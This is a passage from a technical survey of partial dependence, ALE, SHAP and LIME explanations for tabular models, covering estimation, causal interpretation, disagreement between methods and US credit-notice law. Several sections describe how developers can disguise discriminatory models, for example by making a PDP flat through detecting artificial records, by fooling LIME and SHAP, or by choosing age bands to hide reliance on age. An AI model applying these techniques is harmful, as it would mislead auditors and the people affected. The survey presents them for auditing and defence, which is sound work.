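A PDP computed on records the model has not seen has zero estimation bias. Its estimation variance at each feature value is the variance of the ICE curves there divided by the number of records, $n$. If the feature does not interact with others, all ICE curves have the same shape, so a few records are enough to find the shape of the PDP. An ALE plot with $K$ intervals averages only about $n/K$ records in each interval, so its estimation variance is roughly proportional to $K/n$. With 1,000 records and 100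 intervals, each step in the curve is an average over about ten records. Fewer intervals would make the steps more reliable but the curve coarser.

Analysts disagree about whether to draw partial dependence curves with the training data or with separate data. Separate data seem safer because a model may have memorised its training records, but a separate set usually has fewer records. Heiß and colleagues compared three options in simulations with 1,250 or 10,000 records. They drew the curves with the training data, with the fifth of the records they had kept out of training, or by cross-validation. For cross-validation, they trained five models, each without a different fifth of the records, drew each model's curve with the fifth left out of its training, and averaged the five curves.

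The table gives the total variance of the curves for one feature with a joint effect, using 1,250 records and XGBoost. The overfitted models had settings that made them memorise noise.

| Curve and model | Training data | Separate fifth | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, well-tuned model | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PDP, overfitted model | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, well-tuned model | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
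| ALE, overfitted model | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

Using the training data added no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. Using a smaller, separate set of records did more harm, especially to ALE plots, where 250 records left only two or three for each of about 100 intervals. Heiß and colleagues therefore consider the training data safe to use and often preferable, and they consider cross-validation a good alternative when the model may be overfitted. They tested only two kinds of model on data with few features, so the advice may not hold for a table with hundreds of columns.

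More data does not necessarily fix extrapolation. In one of their simulations, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and a joint effect. For well-tuned models, the next table gives the average squared error of the first feature's curve, drawn with separate data. The additive model sums smooth functions of single features and pairs of features, which matches the form of the true relationship.

| Model and curve | 1,250 records | 10,000 records |
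|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, PDP | 0.301 | 0.180 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Additive model, PDP | 0.009 | 0.002 |

With eight times as many records, the error of XGBoost's ALE plot fell by about 90%, but the error of its PDP fell by only 40%. Almost all of the PDP's remaining error was bias. The most likely cause is extrapolation, because the additive model's PDP was accurate on the same data, and the additive model has the right form to predict well for unusual combinations of feature values.

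### Hiding a feature from the plot

Since a PDP depends partly on records that do not occur, a developer can change the plot without changing many real predictions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, built such an attack. It replaces the model $f$ with

$$a(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if the record looks real}\\ g(x) & \text{if it looks artificial}\end{cases}$$

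To distinguish the two kinds of record, the attacker trains a classifier on the real data and on artificial records in which every feature has an independent random value. The attacker then chooses $g$ so that the average comes out as desired. Let $\lambda$ be the share of altered records that look artificial when the feature has value $v$, $r$ the average of $f$ over the others, and $t$ the height the attacker wants for the PDP. Then

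$$g=\frac{t-(1-\lambda)\,r}{\lambda}$$

Suppose again that $x_1=x_2$ in all real records and that the original model outputs $x_1$. The attacker wants a flat PDP at 0.5 and treats a record as artificial if the features differ by more than 0.3. At $x_1=0$, 70% of the altered records are artificial and the original model outputs 0 for the rest, so $g$ must be $0.5/0.7=0.71$. At $x_1=1$, the original model outputs 1 for the 30% that are not artificial, so $g$ must be $(0.5-0.3)/0.7=0.29$. The PDP is now a horizontal line, but the prediction for every real record still equals $x_1$.

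Xin and colleagues tried the attack on a model that predicts car insurance claims from 14 features. The driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with the age of the driving licence. They made the PDPs for the driver's age and the car's value nearly flat at the same time while keeping almost all of the original predictions. The attack also worked for age and race in a model that predicts whether defendants in Florida will reoffend, where no feature had a correlation with age stronger than 0.58. In a simulation, correlations of 0.3 between six features were enough. A classifier that labels more records as artificial makes the PDP flatter but also changes the predictions for more real people. Attacks on SHAP and LIME use the same method.

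In its guidelines, the US association of state insurance regulators expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to submit plots of how each feature relates to the prediction. But Xin and colleagues show that a flat line in such a plot for age does not prove that the model ignores age.

Other plots would reveal this particular attack. In the example with equal features, the ICE curve for a record with $x_2=0.1$ follows the original model up to $x_1=0.4$ and then jumps to about 0.65. The ALE plot keeps its slope of 1 because it only uses predictions for records that look real. But a developer can defeat both plots by replacing $x_1$ with $x_2$ in the formula. All curves for $x_1$ are then flat, and every real prediction stays the same. This can also happen unintentionally if a model uses a close substitute for age or race. A flat curve for age shows at most that the model does not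 use the age column directly, so an auditor who wants to know whether old and young drivers pay different prices should compare the predictions for actual old and young drivers.

### When the curve shows a cause

It is tempting to read a PDP as showing what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the feature in the world. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this reading is sometimes correct, because the formula for the PDP is the same as one that statisticians use to estimate causal effects. Let $Y(v)$ be the outcome a person would have if someone set feature $x_j$ to $v$. Under certain conditions,

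$$\mathbb{E}[Y(v)]=\int \mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid x_j=v,\;x_{-j}\big]\;p(x_{-j})\;dx_{-j}$$

The PDP estimates the left-hand side if the model's prediction is close to the expected outcome inside the integral. According to *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, this requires an accurate model, a way to visualise its output, and enough knowledge of the subject to check the back-door criterion.

The criterion refers to a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines a back-door path as one that connects the feature to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing to the feature. For example, severe illness may lead doctors to give a higher dose of a drug and also make death more likely. Dose and death are then correlated even if the drug has no effect. The other features in the model satisfy the criterion if they block all such paths and none of them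 is an effect of the feature. In this example, the model has to include severity.

Both parts of the criterion often fail. Zhu and Apley recall that citrus fruit prevented scurvy in sailors but boiled citrus juice did not, because boiling destroys vitamin C. A model that predicts scurvy from citrus alone would give a steep PDP, and a navy that relied on the plot might hand out boiled juice. Including more features can also be a mistake. Suppose that an extra hour of exercise per week directly lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by 0.3 percentage points. It also lowers blood pressure by 2 units, and each unit reduces the risk by another 0.5 points, so the total reduction is 1.3 points. If the model includes blood pressure, the PDP for exercise holds blood pressure fixed and shows a reduction of only 0.3 points.

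Even with the right features, the data have to contain the relevant combinations of feature values. If doctors never give a low dose to severely ill patients, the PDP has to extrapolate to predict what a low dose would do to them, and no plot can make up for the missing cases. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, lists this requirement, called overlap, among the conditions for a causal reading.

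### Describing only the model

Most of these conditions do not matter to the many users who want to understand only the model. Its prediction depends only on the features, so no hidden cause can distort the relation between the two. Zhu and Apley take this view, treating the fitted model as a given function and asking how each feature mathematically affects its output. The answers can also suggest what to investigate in a later study.

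PDPs have an advantage over ALE plots for this purpose. If the model is a sum of a term for $x_j$ and a term for the other features, both plots reproduce the term for $x_j$ exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. If the model is a product of two such terms, the PDP still has the right shape, but an ALE plot can have a different one when the features are correlated, as the example $x_1x_2$ shows. Xin and colleagues cite an argument by the statistician Ulrike Grömping that PDPs are conceptually sounder than ALE plots.

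Zhao objects that explanations of a model are meaningful only if they are causal, and that this requires knowing how the features affect each other. Suppose a model outputs $x_2$, which is 1 or −1 at random. If $x_2$ is the product of $x_1$ and another random sign, flipping the sign of $x_1$ in the world also flips $x_2$ and reverses the prediction. If $x_2$ doesn't depend on $x_1$, changing $x_1$ has no effect on the prediction, but the PDP for $x_1$ is flat in both cases.

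The objection matters to a person who wants to know how their own prediction would change if they exercised more, because their blood pressure would change as well. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know how a hospital's model reacts when a blood pressure monitor fails. The faulty reading changes only one column, so the model receives the kind of mismatched record that a PDP averages over. The PDP's value of 1.96 at $x_1=0$ is a useful warning for this engineer, because it is the model's average output if one of two matching sensors gets stuck at zero.

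## How far can SHAP and LIME scores be trusted on tabular data?

SHAP and LIME scores can suggest which columns of a table to examine, but they rarely establish how much each column contributed to a prediction. The scores depend on how the software fills in missing values, how wide a neighbourhood it samples and how the table records each feature. Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and a developer can build a discriminatory model that looks harmless under both SHAP and LIME.

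### Two ways to remove a column

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the columns they treat as unknown. Marginal SHAP, the common version, uses values from the whole dataset, and conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known columns.

Suppose a model reads a person's weight, $x_1$, but not their body mass index (BMI), $x_2$, and simply outputs $x_1$. Both columns have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The scores are

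$$\text{marginal: }\;\phi_1=x_1,\;\;\phi_2=0\qquad\qquad \text{conditional: }\;\phi_1=x_1-\frac{\rho\,x_2}{2},\;\;\phi_2=\frac{\rho\,x_2}{2}$$

If weight and BMI have a correlation of 0.9 and a person has a value of 2 in both columns, marginal SHAP assigns 2 to weight and 0 to BMI, while conditional SHAP assigns 1.1 to weight and 0.9 to BMI. Learning BMI first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, but learning it after weight adds nothing. BMI's conditional score is the average of these two contributions, 1.8 and 0.

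According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal SHAP concerns how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while conditional SHAP concerns how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the marginal version for debugging because it can show whether a model uses BMI or weight.

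Conditional SHAP can help when a lender has left race out of a model but other columns reveal it. Marginal SHAP always gives race a score of zero in this case, while conditional SHAP can give it a higher one. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find the columns that reveal race. Conditional scores are harder to estimate, and the estimates converge more slowly when features are strongly correlated. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added BMI to the explanation of a model that did not use it, the other features' scores fell.

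Marginal scores can be misleadingly large when columns are nearly identical, because they depend on predictions for records that never occur. For example, the model $6x_1-5x_2$ discussed earlier outputs 1 for a record with both values at 1. If the two columns are equal and average zero, marginal SHAP gives scores of 6 and −5, while conditional SHAP gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Neither version shows what causes the outcome. *FADO* (2026) tested three variants of SHAP on simulated data with known causes. All three gave scores of 0.37 to 0.70 to a feature that revealed the outcome but did not affect it, as a record of debt-collection letters would reveal that a borrower had defaulted. The variants performed similarly, so their agreement is not evidence of a causal effect.

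### LIME's neighbourhood and random samples

For tables, LIME usually fits its linear function to artificial records in which each column has a separately drawn random value. The width of the neighbourhood can change even the sign of a score. Take $f(t)=t^3-t$ at $t=0$, where the slope is −1. If the weighted samples have a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $s$, the fitted slope is

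$$3s^2-1$$

The score is −0.97 for a neighbourhood width of $s=0.1$ and 2 for $s=1$. The narrow neighbourhood gives roughly the gradient, while the wide one includes regions where the function rises steeply. Both results are valid, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell which width produced it.

Because the samples are random, LIME can also give different scores for the same record each time it runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Patel ran LIME and KernelSHAP several times on the predictions for 120 people. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features usually stayed the same for both. Part of the difference may arise because KernelSHAP ran the model on about 60,000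 records per explanation and LIME on 5,000.

Taking four times as many samples should roughly halve the random differences between LIME runs, but it cannot correct a poor linear fit. In Patel's test, LIME's linear function typically accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the model's output. A user can check for both problems by rerunning LIME with different random seeds and measuring how well the linear function fits.

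### Putting ages into bands

Recording age in bands such as "under 50" instead of in years can change a SHAP score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to its output for each year of age, and the average age is 45. Marginal SHAP gives a 30-year-old's age a score of −0.30. If the software replaces every age under 50 with 40 before running the model, and the average stays at 45, the score becomes −0.10.

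*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US census data. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 bands and replaced each age with the median of its band, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. In other tests, they retrained the model on the banded data, and age moved by as many as 20 places for some people.

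A company could hide its reliance on age from an auditor by choosing how to group ages into bands. Hwang and colleagues used software to search for the band boundaries that made age look least important to a fixed model. With two bands, the scores still added up to the original decision for 88.6% of people in the income data. Merging racial categories was even less conspicuous. In a model that predicts who has public health insurance, combining the White and Black categories reduced the apparent importance of race to almost zero, and 98% of explanations still matched the original decision.

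Patel proved that KernelSHAP's scores are correct for the banded data. Banding the ages before they reach the model has exactly the same effect as explaining the original model for a person whose age has changed, by comparing that person with others whose ages have also changed. However, a reader may take the scores to describe the person's actual age.

Patel tried six sets of bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same but age's SHAP score moved by more than the usual variation between runs. The overall ranking hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979. That stability is more reassuring than the shifts of 20 places, which were extreme cases with retrained models, but it comes from one model and 120 people. LIME's age score moved by more than its own random variation for only two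 of the six sets of bands, partly because that variation was larger.

### Comparing the scores of similar people

SHAP software can plot a feature's scores for many people against the feature's values. A rising line does not guarantee that an individual's prediction would rise with the feature, though readers may take it that way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees that age has a score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of the paper's examples, the scores rose with age among patients similar to the one being examined, but raising only that patient's age lowered the prediction.

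This can happen because changing one feature may also change the scores of the others. If the model is again the product $x_1x_2$, and the features are independent and average zero, marginal SHAP gives each feature half the product. For a person with $x_2=3$, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 raises the output from 6 to 9, but the score of $x_1$ rises only from 3 to 4.5. The other half of the increase goes to $x_2$. The plot matches the change in the prediction only if the model is additive, or close to it, at least among similar people.

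Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should test this and report the result on an "explanation card". Their software varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and draws the range of the resulting changes in the prediction around the SHAP scores. The doctor can use the plot to estimate how age affects the prediction if this range is narrow, but not if it is wide.

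### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. Most of them cared about the top features, their order and their signs, but not the exact scores.

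The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features of two explanations. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two sets of top features, feature agreement is

$$\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same rank and sign. Suppose one explanation ranks income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another ranks debt (−), income (+) and age (−). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, rank agreement is 1/3 and signed rank agreement is 0. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

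Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets. One described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and the other 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several people. The methods seemed to agree more on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five from the same seven features share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average.

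The researchers used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so random variation is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Much of it follows from how the methods define their scores. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, as the gradient and gradient times input did in the two-investment example.

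In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their reasons often included the method's theory or publication date, its fit with their intuition, or the popularity of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. None of these reasons shows that the chosen explanation is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

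### Two benchmarks from 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared methods on synthetic datasets with 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The classes depended on weighted sums in the linear task, a mixture of curves and products in the sparse task, and mainly products in the interaction task. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the known evidence.

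| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Among the four established methods, LIME was best on the linear task and worst on the other two. On the interaction task, 63% of its attribution went to irrelevant features, compared with 70% for a method that gives every feature the same score. SHAP was more consistent, but half of its attribution on that task went to irrelevant features.

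AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It weakens the parts of the gradient that are usually small across the training data, then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average. It had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, but the comparison favoured it. For the two non-linear tasks, Katakam defined the correct scores as gradient times input for the function that generated the data. SHAP and LIME compute different quantities, and the trained network may also differ from that function.

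Katakam removed the top features from two real datasets and retrained the model. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 for census incomes and from 0.374 to 0.383 for credit card defaults. Integrated Gradients did best on the census data and LIME on the credit card data, while AGOP-IxG came last on the census data. Such small differences give little reason to prefer any method for ranking features globally.

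In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on 32 datasets with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. They grouped the results by model accuracy and by whether the predictions were correct. The table gives the range of the group averages.

| Method | Match with the effect of removing features (high is good) | Output after removing top features (low is good) | Change in scores after small input changes (low is good) |
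|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| Single-feature removal | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

Single-feature removal scored best by a wide margin on the first test, but that test also removes features and records the effect, so it largely checks the method against itself. The second test barely distinguished the methods. In the third, LIME's scores were much more stable than KernelSHAP's, but stability alone is weak evidence, because a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, although one dataset had 1,776 features, so part of its instability may be estimation error. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with better explanations.

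### Models built to mislead SHAP and LIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built racist classifiers that looked harmless in both methods' explanations. As in the attack on partial dependence plots, the model discriminates on real records but behaves harmlessly on those it detects as artificial. LIME tests the model almost entirely on artificial records, so the linear function it fits describes the harmless behaviour.

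SHAP also uses the real record, but this reveals little. Suppose a model with ten columns outputs 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and half of the people belong to that group. For a member, the undisguised model's SHAP score is 0.5 for group membership and 0 for every other column. The disguised model gives the same outputs for real records but a constant for every record that mixes values from two people. As SHAP fills in the member's values one column at a time, the average output changes only at the first column and the last. Each column is equally likely to be first or last, so all ten get 0.05. The scores still add up to 0.5, but group membership looks no more important than any other column.

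*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Another approach is to fill gaps with more realistic values, as conditional SHAP does, which should make artificial records harder to detect, depending on how well the software can imitate the real data. This approach doesn't protect against every attack, however. Hwang and colleagues describe one that leaves the model unchanged and instead selects the comparison records so that a protected feature gets a lower score. Auditors can prevent this by choosing the records themselves.

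### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender must not leave out any principal reason. The interpretation does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. The duty remains in force, although the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

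This duty makes conditional SHAP a risky choice, because it can give a high score to a column the model never reads. Marginal SHAP avoids that problem, as does Baseline Shapley, a version that fills all gaps from a single reference record. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Baseline Shapley to select the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. It combines related columns into factors such as "credit history" and compares the applicant with an approved profile. It then divides the difference in the model's score among the factors and names those with the largest shares. The score is the logarithm of the odds of default:

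$$s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. The shares justify a limited statement: relative to this approved profile, these factors account for the largest parts of the difference in score. A different profile can produce different reasons. The researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain where the applicant fell short of approval, not how they differ from an especially strong applicant. The procedure allows this choice, and one of the methods suggested in the official interpretation makes a similar comparison.

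The shares do not show which change would help the applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Baseline Shapley gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, even though fixing either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4.

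Suppose this applicant's score is 3.5 and the lender refuses anyone above 0.

| Factor corrected | Share | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments (named) | 3 | 0.5 | refused |
| Credit inquiries (named) | 2.5 | 1 | refused |
| Use of available credit (not named) | 2 | −0.5 | approved |
| Short credit history (not named) | 2 | −0.5 | approved |

If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, fixing that one error would reverse the decision, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

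Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement rule. They conclude that a lender who uses Baseline Shapley has to justify using shares of a joint effect to choose which reasons the applicant sees.
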